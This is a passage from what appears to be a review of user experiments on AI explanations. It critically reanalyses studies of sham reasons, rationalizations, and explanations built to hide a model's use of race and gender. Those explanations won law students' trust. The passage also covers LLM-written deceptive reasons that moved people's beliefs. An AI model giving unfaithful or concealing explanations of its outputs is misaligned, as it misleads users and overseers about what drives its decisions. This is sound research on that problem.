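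Only 15 or 16 people heard each version of the small request, so the rise from 60% to 93% is a difference of five people. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, puts the standard error of that rise at 14 percentage points. Across small and large favours combined, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 points, which is no clear effect. The theory also requires the empty reason to work better for small favours than for large ones, but the estimated difference is 33 points with a standard error of 19, so it too could be due to chance. One of the two experimenters knew the hypotheses, which may have affected how he asked.

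Later experiments did not reproduce the result. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports three more studies at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people. In the first, people agreed less often when the reason was within the asker's control ("I don't want to wait") than when it was not ("I feel really sick"), so they must have taken in the reason. The other two did not replicate the original finding either, although Folkes did not use exactly the same requests. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the experiment's famous conclusion that any reason will do.

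### Sham explanations in software

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested sham explanations in an app that recommends meals. They asked 30 people, all with a background in IT, to plan meals for a mother who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw sham explanations, for instance that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw fuller explanations, which described calculations of calories and nutritional values and gave the system's certainty.

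Nine of the ten people in the sham group agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, as did all ten who saw the fuller explanations and two of those who saw none. Eight people in the sham group also agreed that the explanations had made it easier to understand how the algorithm worked, although they contained almost no information about that. Four people in each group that saw explanations chose the salad, compared with nobody in the group that saw none.

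With groups of ten, chance would produce a gap as large as 0 against 4 about one time in eleven. The sham text also had some content, since it told participants that they would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. They may have acted on the promise of a best result, which the version without explanations did not make.

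The fuller explanations were not faithful either, because the app was a mock-up that showed fixed recommendations without calculating anything. The experiment suggests that users can trust detailed and nearly empty explanations to a similar degree, but it leaves open how a faithful explanation would compare with either.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers include a sham group as well as a group without explanations, so that they can calculate two effects separately:

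effect of seeing any reason = result with sham explanation − result with no explanation

effect of the content = result with real explanation − result with sham explanation

For the salad, the effect of seeing any reason was four people out of ten, and the effect of the content was zero.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, ran a larger test on a subject people have their own opinions about. Each of 80 participants saw ten old entries from the Eurovision Song Contest, an annual competition between countries. They read the lyrics, could play a 20-second clip, and judged whether each song had come first or last. They then saw predictions from a fictitious AI, which they were told had learned from artists' names, countries and lyrics, and could change their answers. The researchers chose the predictions so that half were right and about half contradicted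 the participant's own answers. For 40 participants, each prediction came with an invented reason that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

Spillner and colleagues conclude that people who saw invented reasons followed the AI slightly less but reported more trust in it. Neither finding is secure. When the AI disagreed with participants, they switched to its answer 8% of the time, with or without the reasons. When the AI was right, they switched in 11% of cases in both groups. When it was wrong, they switched in 7% of cases with reasons and 9% without. The claim that they followed the AI less is based mainly on how many people switched at least once, which was 7 of 40 with reasons and 10 of 40 without. That is a fall of 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 25 points to a rise of about 10.

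The finding on trust comes from the 31 people who completed an optional questionnaire. On a scale from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 for the 15 who had seen reasons and −0.55 for the 16 who had not, so both groups leaned towards distrust. These people were not typical of the sample, since only one of the 16 without reasons had switched any answer, compared with a quarter of their whole group. On a different question, however, participants who had seen reasons were more doubtful that the AI could pick the next winner.

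The groups differed before the reasons appeared. Participants who would later see reasons got 70% of the songs right on their own, compared with 63% in the other group, and took longer to answer. Three of them recognised several songs. This group therefore had better grounds for keeping their first answers, which could hide a persuasive effect of the reasons.

The study provides better evidence on whether people recognise an invented reason. Of the 23 participants who commented on plausibility, 16 called the reasons at least partly plausible and two called them implausible. Five of the 16 added that the AI had too little information to predict well, and one noticed that its reasons contradicted each other from song to song. Nobody mentioned that some reasons referred to things the AI could not have known, such as the singer's delivery.

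When Spillner and colleagues asked what the AI had based its answers on, 12 people named the content of the lyrics. They may have believed the reasons they were shown, but the researchers had already told everyone that the AI used the lyrics. Asking the group that saw no reasons the same question would have shown how many people give that answer anyway.

### Explanations that hide what a model uses

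In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found a much larger effect with explanations that omitted objectionable features of a model. Their model used race and gender to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They compared the model's own rules with three other sets of rules, which they presented as explanations of the model. Each of these three sets matched the model's predictions in 97% to 99% of cases, but two of them mentioned neither race nor gender.

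Such explanations can exist because features can be correlated. If two facts about defendants always go together, a rule based on one matches the model's predictions as well as a rule based on the other, whichever fact the model uses. Researchers call the degree of match *fidelity*. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still cite different features from those the model uses, so a high fidelity score does not establish that an explanation is faithful.

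The participants were 41 law students, whom the researchers describe as domain experts. Each saw either the model's rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Cites race and gender | Cites past jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | yes | no | 9.1% |
| Explanation | yes | yes | 10% |
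| Explanation | no | no | 70% |
| Explanation | no | yes | 88% |

These percentages are rough because each group had only about ten people. The last one must contain an error or leave someone out, because the other three imply groups of 11, 10 and 10, which leaves ten people for the last group, and 88% is not a possible share of ten. But the difference between one person in 11 and seven in ten is too large to attribute to chance.

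These explanations affected trust through their content. The one that cited race and gender produced no more trust than the model's own rules, and participants' comments confirm that they were looking for those two features. Their judgments were sensible given what they had read, since they rejected a model they thought used race and accepted one they thought did not. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, but participants still drew conclusions about what the model used.

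The set-up may have enlarged the effect, because the same students had earlier voted on which features a bail model should leave out and so probably had race and gender in mind. They made no decisions about defendants, so the experiment does not show whether they would have followed the model's wrong predictions. In an additional test, six other students could explore the model through several explanations, including ones organised by race and gender, and only one trusted it. Letting users explore a model this way may reduce misplaced trust, but six people are too few to establish that.

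### Slanted reasons for a recommendation

An accurate explanation can also mislead through what it selects. Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, asked 129 people to choose repeatedly among three films they had not seen. A recommender system had used each person's ratings of other films to predict which of the three would suit them best and which least. The explanation for each film gave four points from viewers' reviews, as a list or a short paragraph. A neutral explanation had two favourable and two unfavourable points. In the slanted version, at least three of the four points about one film were favourable, or at least three were unfavourable. None of the explanations described why the system had recommended the film.

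Balog and colleagues emphasise that a favourable slant increased choices of the least suitable film by almost 19% and an unfavourable slant reduced choices of the most suitable film by 9%. These relative changes correspond to a rise from 32% to 38% of choices for the least suitable film and a fall from 40% to 37% for the most suitable. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases.

Comparing the two slants with each other gives stronger evidence. People chose the most suitable film 49% of the time when its explanation was favourable and 37% when it was unfavourable. The figures were 42% and 30% for the middle film, and 38% and 21% for the least suitable. Averaged across the three films, they were 43% and 29%. Each of the six individual percentages is based on roughly 170 choices, so the 14-point gap between the averages has an interval of about ±6 points if each person's choices are independent.

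The slant clearly changed what people chose, but it is less clear that they chose worse, because the system's ranking was only a prediction and nobody watched the films and reported back. Unexpectedly, people chose the least suitable film more often with neutral explanations (32% of the time) than with no explanation (26%). Balog and colleagues suggest that this could be noise, or that a mixture of praise and criticism encourages people to take a chance on a film.

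### Reasons for wrong verdicts on true and false claims

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasons make people believe false statements. Participants rated each of 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI label it true or false, and could then revise their rating. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw a reason for it. Everyone saw some correct and some incorrect labels. According to the regression tables, 589 people rated news headlines and 610 rated trivia.

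Danry and colleagues call a reason deceptive if it defends a wrong verdict and honest if it defends a right one. Neither kind is a faithful explanation, because the researchers fixed the verdicts first and then had the language model GPT-3 write reasons to fit them. Comparing deceptive with honest reasons therefore tests the effect of a false argument, not of unfaithfulness. Measuring what a rationalization adds requires comparing wrong verdicts with and without a reason.

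In their text, Danry and colleagues report that adding a deceptive reason to a wrong label changed belief by 0.32 points for false headlines and by −0.72 for true ones. Both figures are interaction terms, which measure how much one effect differs from another, so neither is the change in the average rating. The average ratings follow from adding up the coefficients in the regression table:

| Headline | AI's verdict | Label only | Label and reason | Change |
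|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | right | 1.68 | 1.61 | −0.07 |
| False | wrong | 2.39 | 2.64 | +0.25 |
| True | right | 3.62 | 3.77 | +0.15 |
| True | wrong | 2.61 | 2.36 | −0.25 |

Reasons for wrong verdicts moved beliefs about a quarter of a point further from the truth. The label itself had a larger effect. When no reason was given, belief in false headlines was 0.71 points higher with a wrong label than with a right one, and belief in true headlines was 1.01 points lower. For trivia, labels alone moved beliefs by more than a point, and reasons had no clear additional effect. Participants may have known so little about the trivia answers that they deferred to the label.

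The title's claim that deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones comes from an unplanned analysis. The researchers measured how far each rating moved in either direction and found that ratings moved 0.29 to 0.40 points further after a deceptive reason than after an honest one. Part of this difference may arise because ratings cannot move past the ends of the scale. Someone who already rates a false headline at 1.5 can drop by only half a point after an honest reason but can rise by 3.5 points after a deceptive one.

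Danry and colleagues also recorded whether each reason, if true, would support the verdict. When a deceptive reason did not support the claim that a false headline was true, the average rating was about 2.35, almost the same as with the wrong label alone. When the reason did support the claim, the average was about 2.58. That figure may be too low, because the analysis appears to include ratings made without any reason. For true headlines, people accepted weak arguments about as readily as strong ones. Participants could detect some bad arguments, but not reliably.

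### Reasoning with a planted error

Flawed explanations test this kind of detection directly. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six factual questions each, with an AI's answer and its step-by-step reasoning. For three of the questions, the reasoning contained a planted factual or logical error. The researchers also varied whether the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither.

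Participants accepted 94% of answers when the reasoning was correct and 86% when it contained an error. The drop may reflect people rejecting correct answers rather than catching wrong ones. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast. The flawed version of the reasoning places Miami in California but still reaches the correct answer, so anyone who rejected the answer because of the error made a mistake. If the other questions followed this pattern, the planted errors made participants' decisions worse by lowering H, the share of right answers that people accept.

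The high acceptance rate is also ambiguous. Some participants may have missed the error, while others may have noticed it and accepted the answer because they knew it was right. Sun and colleagues asked participants whether the reasoning seemed correct, which could have separated the two groups, but they do not report the responses. In written comments, some participants described reasoning that contradicted a correct answer and said it made them warier.

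The closing sentence had at least as large an effect as the error. Participants accepted 96% of answers when it expressed certainty, 91% when there was no such sentence and 84% when it expressed doubt. Their average confidence in their own decisions was 5.96, 5.59 and 5.31 out of 7, respectively. The sentence added no evidence about the question, and because the researchers attached it to sound and flawed reasoning alike, it didn't indicate which reasoning was sound.

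The experiment does not show whether seeing reasoning helped or harmed people overall, because every participant had reasoning available. One group had to press a button to see it, but this made no significant difference. Sun and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that incorrect reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning.

A flawed explanation can still be faithful, since a model can reach its answer through a mistaken step and report that step accurately. The errors in Sun and colleagues' study were unfaithful because the researchers had inserted them. Lim and colleagues also inserted errors into reasoning traces, to study what readers learn about a model.

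### Matching texts for plausibility

A sham explanation is a good placebo only if people find it about as plausible as the real one. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who can't tell a sugar pill from the drug, readers can see when one text is vaguer or clumsier than another. If the sham reads worse, researchers may mistake an effect of poor writing for an effect of the missing information.

People underrate a system when its explanations make little sense to them. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed participants an image classifier with explanations that were either meaningful to people or not. Those who saw the less meaningful explanations significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. But a faithful explanation can still look odd to people, because a model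 may rely on features that no person would use.

The experiments above controlled for plausibility to different degrees. In Eiband and colleagues' study, eight of the ten people in each of the sham and fuller-explanation groups agreed that the scope and content of the explanations were just right. Danry and colleagues checked that their deceptive and honest reasons had similar length, sentiment, reading level and subjectivity, but texts of equal length and tone can still differ in how believable they are. Spillner and colleagues deliberately made their reasons less convincing, because they feared that participants would otherwise have no chance of noticing anything wrong. They did not include faithful explanations for comparison, so their results cannot show whether people respond differently to faithful and unfaithful ones.

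Researchers could have separate readers rate the texts for plausibility before the experiment, then use pairs with similar ratings. With these matched pairs, they can test whether faithfulness itself makes a difference to users. In practice, though, rationalizations may be more plausible than faithful explanations, and matching would remove that advantage. In Palod and colleagues' study, for example, participants found the one-sided text helpful far more often than the model's own trace. To learn what happens when a product shows users a rationalization instead of a faithful explanation, researchers need to compare the texts as users would see them.

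### Why the results conflict

Some of the apparent disagreement between these experiments comes from imprecise estimates. Spillner and colleagues found no increase in the share of people who switched, but their data are compatible with an increase of ten percentage points. Palod and colleagues' estimate for the one-sided text, a rise of 3.8 points in F, is similarly imprecise. Neither result contradicts the quarter-point shift that Danry and colleagues measured with a much larger sample.

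The answer format also affects what a study can detect. Spillner's and Danry's participants both gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change. But Danry's participants could move a slider by a fraction of a point, while Spillner's could only choose "first" or "last". A small loss of confidence would show on the slider but not in the two-way choice.

The participants also had different reasons to resist the AI. Spillner's participants could listen to the songs and believed the AI had only the lyrics and a few facts about each entry. Someone reading an unfamiliar headline has no such advantage over a system that seems to be checking facts. Lakkaraju and Bastani's students could learn which features the model used only from the explanation, and their study found the largest effect.

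The content of the explanation matters too, and the evidence that sham explanations influence people is weaker than their reputation suggests. It comes mainly from five people at a copying machine and four who chose a salad after an app promised the best result. Danry and colleagues cite Folkes to support the claim that uninformative reasons persuade people, but Folkes concluded that people do think about the reasons they hear. There is better evidence that people respond to specific, relevant content. The law students looked for race and gender, and a reason that did not support its verdict did not increase people's belief in false headlines.

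If relevant content persuades users, the most harmful rationalizations may be those that give them a particular false belief, which they then reasonably act on. Closer reading would not have helped the law students, because they could not have learned from the rules they saw that the model used race.

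## Experiments that mix right and wrong advice

Most experiments on explanation interfaces use ordinary explanations rather than deliberately faulty ones. Researchers take an AI that is sometimes wrong, show one group its advice alone and another group the same advice with an explanation, and compare how often each group accepts the right advice (H) and the wrong advice (F). This design is closer to everyday use than one with sham explanations, because participants see the kind of text or highlighting that products display. But the researchers usually don't know whether the explanations are faithful.

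Many of these studies emphasise accuracy, which depends on how often the AI is right as well as on H and F. When there are two possible answers and the AI is right in a share p of cases, adding explanations has this effect:

change in accuracy = p × (change in H) − (1 − p) × (change in F)

If explanations make people accept both right and wrong advice 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 6 points when the AI is right 80% of the time and stays the same when it is right half the time. Explanations can therefore cause harm without changing accuracy, because the extra wrong answers people accept can be offset by extra right ones.

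### Early experiments

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) compared people who decided alone, people who saw an AI's predictions, and people who also saw explanations. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations gave no additional benefit.

In earlier studies, explanations had improved accuracy, but the AI was more accurate than people, so participants could improve just by following it more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Each group had about 100 people, and every group that received advice also saw the AI's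 confidence in it.

For the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words that supported its answer. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. For the book reviews, they improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong.

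Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to distrust the AI on the book reviews because most of its mistakes on that task were obvious and participants found out after each answer whether they had been right. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering logic questions. But the AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews in each set and seven of the 20 logic questions, so a few unusual items could also explain why the tasks differed.

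The explanations for the logic questions were rationalizations, because none of them drew on how the model had reached its answers. One of the researchers condensed a textbook's explanation of each correct answer and wrote a supporting argument for each wrong one, and participants saw the text that matched the AI's choice. This part of the experiment therefore provides direct evidence that rationalizations can reduce accuracy when the AI is wrong, although the researchers had not set out to study rationalizations.

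*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested how a chatbot's explanations affect people's ability to check claims. The study split 80 people into five groups of 16 and asked each person to check 20 claims. People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Those who also read a short explanation by ChatGPT, which included its verdict, were right 74% of the time. ChatGPT's verdict was correct for 78% of the claims. When it was correct, readers of the explanation were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for people who saw only the claim. When it was wrong, those figures were 35% and 49%.

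That loss of 14 points combines the effects of the verdict and the explanation, because no group saw a verdict without reasons. The verdict may account for much of it, since Danry and colleagues found that a label alone moved beliefs more than adding reasons to it did. Readers were also somewhat selective in following ChatGPT. Compared with people who saw only the claim, they chose its answer 26 points more often when it was right and 14 points more often when it was wrong. That corresponds to a rise in d′ from 0.25 to 0.74, though with 16 people per group the size of the rise is very uncertain.

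Another group read two ChatGPT texts, one arguing that the claim was true and one arguing that it was false. They were right on 56% of the claims ChatGPT had misjudged, but on only 73% of the claims it had judged correctly. A group that read Wikipedia passages instead scored 54% and 79%, but took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the readers of ChatGPT's explanation.

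### Explanations, sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the explanation from that of the answer. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, each with an answer from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, half came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, and half came with three links to real and mostly accurate sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations of these three features.

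The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, with d′ and c calculated from those rates. The last two columns cover wrong answers only.

| What came with the answer | H | F | d′ | c | Confidence (1–7) | Would ask a follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 4.92 | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 5.47 | 27.6% |
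| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 | 5.43 | 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 | 5.61 | 25.6% |

In the first row, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so many participants probably already believed the wrong answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that such agreement is not evidence of reliance, so the differences between rows are more informative than the 78.2% itself.

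Averaged over answers with and without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers (H) from 70.3% to 79.1% and of wrong answers (F) from 73.2% to 79.9%. If the judgments are independent, each increase has a 95% interval of about ±5 points, so both intervals exclude zero. Participants became more willing to agree (c fell from −0.58 to −0.82), but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones barely changed (d′ went from −0.09 to −0.03).

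The explanations also made people more satisfied with wrong answers. When there were no sources, participants rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.52 for right ones. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer made participants more confident and less than half as likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. Users who don't ask again lose a chance to discover the mistake, and researchers will miss this harm if they record only whether people accept the answer.

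Sources, by contrast, raised H by 4 points and lowered F by 8, averaged over answers with and without explanations, so d′ rose from −0.26 to 0.13. This happened even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Participants answered correctly 37% of the time when they opened a link beside a wrong answer and 24% of the time when they did not. That gap may overstate the benefit of clicking, because people who check sources may also be more careful in other ways. Participants opened links beside wrong answers slightly less often when there was an explanation (22.1% of the time) than when there was none (27.9%), but the effect of explanations on clicking was only marginally significant.

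Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, 83.3% of those with consistent explanations, and 73.2% of those with no explanation. A consistent explanation seems to make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, and a contradiction seems to remove that effect. But the researchers did not plant the contradictions, so this comparison is between different questions, and the wrong answers to those three may have been easier to reject for other reasons.

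Si and colleagues found supporting evidence in participants' written comments. Of the people who reached the right answer despite a wrong explanation from ChatGPT, about 41% said they had noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. In both studies, people caught some mistakes that were visible in the text, but an explanation that argues consistently from a false premise has no such visible mistake.

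### Persuasive wording

If explanations work by persuading people, more persuasive ones should increase reliance further. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and half predicted whether people in census records earned more than a certain income. Each person made 20 decisions with a prediction from GPT-4o and learned after each one whether they had been right. One group saw only the predictions. The other three also saw explanations written by GPT-4o, with each group shown a different style: neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

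The researchers preregistered predictions that more persuasive explanations would lead people to follow the AI more often, make less accurate decisions and be less well calibrated in their confidence. The results supported none of these predictions. Accuracy and calibration did not differ detectably between the four groups. Participants followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = .03). The increase with persuasive explanations was not significant at the 5% level, and participants appeared to follow the AI less often again when the explanations were extremely persuasive.

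The instruction to be extremely persuasive also produced exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an argument's strength from that of its tone. The feedback after each decision may also have weakened any persuasion, since people saw that the AI was often wrong. A chatbot user who never learns the right answer doesn't have this protection.

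Marusich and colleagues then investigated why following the AI more often had not improved accuracy. They plotted reliance separately for right and wrong predictions and found that it had risen at least as much for the wrong ones, which would mean that explanations reduced people's discernment. However, this finding was exploratory, and they report no significance test for it. Each participant saw only about six wrong predictions, which gives roughly 480 per group across both tasks, so a difference in F between two groups has an interval of about ±6 points.

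Unchanged accuracy does not confirm that participants became less discerning. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so if participants had accepted both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy would have risen by only 2 points. With 1,600 decisions per group, the experiment could easily have missed a change of that size.

### More agreement without better judgment

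A similar increase in agreement can also look like a success. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes a preregistered experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave advice that was right for 75% of the cars. The researchers scored appropriate reliance as the share of correct decisions, so the rise mentioned earlier was a rise in accuracy. Explanations raised this share from 61.8% to 63.9% when people saw only the overall advice, and from 63.1% to 66.9% when they also saw separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details.

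Explanations raised H from 69.9% to 74.6%, averaged over both kinds of display. People overrode wrong advice slightly less often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), so F rose from 60.0% to 62.3%. That change could easily be due to chance, since its interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 8. Sensitivity (d′) may have improved a little, from 0.27 to 0.35, but not by a measurable amount.

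Explanations came with a measured improvement in accuracy of about 3 points. If H and F had changed by the same amounts but the AI had been right half the time, the improvement would have been 1 point. If the AI had been right a third of the time, there would have been no improvement. The evidence that accuracy improved is also weak, because the registered one-sided test gave p = .025 and the two-sided interval reaches zero effect.

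The separate assessments increased agreement with the AI more clearly. They raised H from 69.8% to 74.7% and F from 58.1% to 64.2%, which left d′ almost unchanged (0.31 and 0.30). The effect came from cars whose two assessments agreed. For those cars, people overrode wrong advice 37.5% of the time when the assessments were hidden and 25.0% when they were visible. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made no difference. People apparently treated agreement between the assessments as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the assessments agreed or not.

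This display is a rationalization, although the researchers present it as showing how the system reached its advice. They asked GPT-5.1 to assess each car three times, separately: from the photographs, from the technical details and from both. The third assessment was the overall advice, so the other two had not contributed to it. People who saw those two agree with the advice could easily take them for its basis.

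Explanations can also affect people who only partly follow the AI. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate the suitability of six job applicants from 0 to 100 after seeing each applicant's CV and an algorithm's rating. Three of the algorithm's ratings were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five factors, such as grades and English skills, had supposedly affected each rating. For the inaccurate ratings, the researchers lowered the bars to match, so a chart might show good grades lowering an applicant's rating.

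People who saw charts stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings than people who did not, although the researchers had expected them to compare the charts with the CVs and notice the mistakes. The charts had little effect on how closely people followed accurate ratings. They also made people feel they understood the algorithm better, raising that score from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5. The analysis of the ratings was exploratory. The paper reports the analysis's key result as p < .001, but the printed test statistic implies a p-value of about .007. Because the researchers invented the charts, these results are again evidence about rationalizations and not only about explanations in general.

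### Explanations that make checking cheaper

People could have found the charts' errors by checking them against the CVs, but that took effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this effort determines whether explanations help. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the chance of a mistake. If reading the explanation takes about as much work as solving the problem, many will accept the AI's answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem.

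They tested this in five experiments, with 731 people in all, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the correct exit 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half the participants saw only its choice, while the others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

For the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted significantly fewer wrong answers. The estimated reduction was 1.74 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76. The estimate for medium mazes was 0.92, but its interval included zero, and there was no sign of a difference for small mazes. A later experiment with different participants also found the reduction for large mazes.

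The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants got the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no route. When the highlighting turned blue after the route crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

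These results disprove the general claim that explanations can't reduce over-reliance. The routes helped even though they were not faithful. The researchers had drawn them, so the routes did not show how any model had chosen an exit. They helped because anyone could check them against the maze. An unbroken route to an exit proves the exit is correct, however the AI found it.

Few explanations have this property. In a maze, every route to a wrong exit has to cross a wall, but a language model can write a coherent argument for a false claim. In an example from Si and colleagues, ChatGPT was asked to support the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. He ranks fifth, but ChatGPT wrote that, according to Wikipedia, he ranks third. A reader couldn't detect the error from that text alone and would have to look up the ranking. The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment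 made that kind of checking easier, and they were the only addition that lowered F.

Vasconcelos and colleagues' account also fits most of the failures. Reading an argument about a logic question takes about as much thought as answering it, and comparing a chart with a CV takes about as much as rating the applicant. But the account doesn't explain why explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers in some of these studies. If people had ignored the explanations because using them took too much effort, F would have stayed the same, as it did with the written directions. The increase suggests people took the explanation as a reason to believe the answer.

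### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, which reduces the uncertainty caused by small samples. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that adding explanations to an AI's predictions had no effect on people's performance. This agrees with most of the individual experiments, but it measures only overall performance. Explanations may still change people's decisions, because we would expect an average effect near zero if they raised both H and F and researchers tested them with moderately accurate AI systems.

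The choice of comparison group can also change the apparent result. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled data from 4,589 participants and compared decisions with explained AI advice to decisions without help. As in the study of ChatGPT's fact-checking, people could do better in that comparison because of the advice alone, even if the explanations had no effect.

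A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues used a stricter standard, comparing people working with an AI to whichever of the two was better alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites its finding that, across 106 experiments, the teams did worse on average. If explanations generally helped people catch the AI's mistakes while accepting its good advice, such teams should often beat both. But the experiments tested many kinds of human–AI work, so the result is only weak evidence about explanations.

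Meta-analyses would be more useful here if they pooled the rates of accepting right advice (H) and wrong advice (F) separately, but some researchers still publish only accuracy, or show H and F in a graph without the numbers.

### Explanations of unknown faithfulness

Most of these experiments did not test whether the explanations were faithful. Kim and colleagues say that their explanations describe why an answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its prediction before its explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the prediction and may not describe how the model reached it. Bansal and colleagues highlighted the reviews using LIME, which approximates how a model behaves near a particular input and can be wrong.

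These studies therefore measure the effect of explanations in general, which may be a mixture of two effects. If a share s of the explanations are rationalizations, then

measured effect = s × (effect of rationalizations) + (1 − s) × (effect of faithful explanations)

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised F by an average of 6.7 points. If half of them were rationalizations, the data would fit three possibilities equally well: the rationalizations raised F by 13.4 points and the faithful explanations had no effect, both kinds raised it by 6.7 points, or only the faithful explanations raised it.

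Comparing right and wrong advice does not isolate the effect of rationalizations, because both right and wrong answers can come with either a faithful explanation or a rationalization. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that unfaithful explanations may give users unjustified confidence. To find out whether they do this more than faithful explanations, researchers would have to test whether each explanation is faithful to the model before showing it to participants.

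A company deciding whether to add explanations to a product may only need to know their average effect. If explanations raise F, users accept more mistakes, whether or not the explanations are faithful. To decide whether to spend money on making its explanations more faithful, the company would need to know the effects of faithful and unfaithful explanations separately. If users respond to both in the same way, making explanations more faithful would not reduce over-reliance.

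The explanations that researchers invented had different effects. The arguments for the logic questions led people to make more mistakes when the AI was wrong, and the charts about job applicants kept people closer to wrong ratings. The routes highlighted on the largest mazes led to fewer such mistakes, because people could easily see where a route crossed a wall. One would expect this if readers respond to how plausible an explanation looks and cannot tell whether it is faithful. But the tasks, participants and formats all differed, and none of these experiments compared faithful and unfaithful explanations of the same answers.

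## Tests of what users learn about the model

If a model's stated reason is its real one, people who know the reason should be better at predicting what the model will do next. Researchers can test this by showing participants an output and its explanation, then asking what the model will output for a slightly different input. They score each prediction against what the model actually does, even when the model is wrong. This design comes closest to measuring rationalization because it tests the user's belief about what the output depended on, which a rationalization would distort. Experiments on whether users accept a model's advice don't test that belief, since someone can accept a right answer while being mistaken about how the model reached it.

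The main measure is simulatability gain:

simulatability gain = (share of predictions that are right with the explanation) − (share that are right without it)

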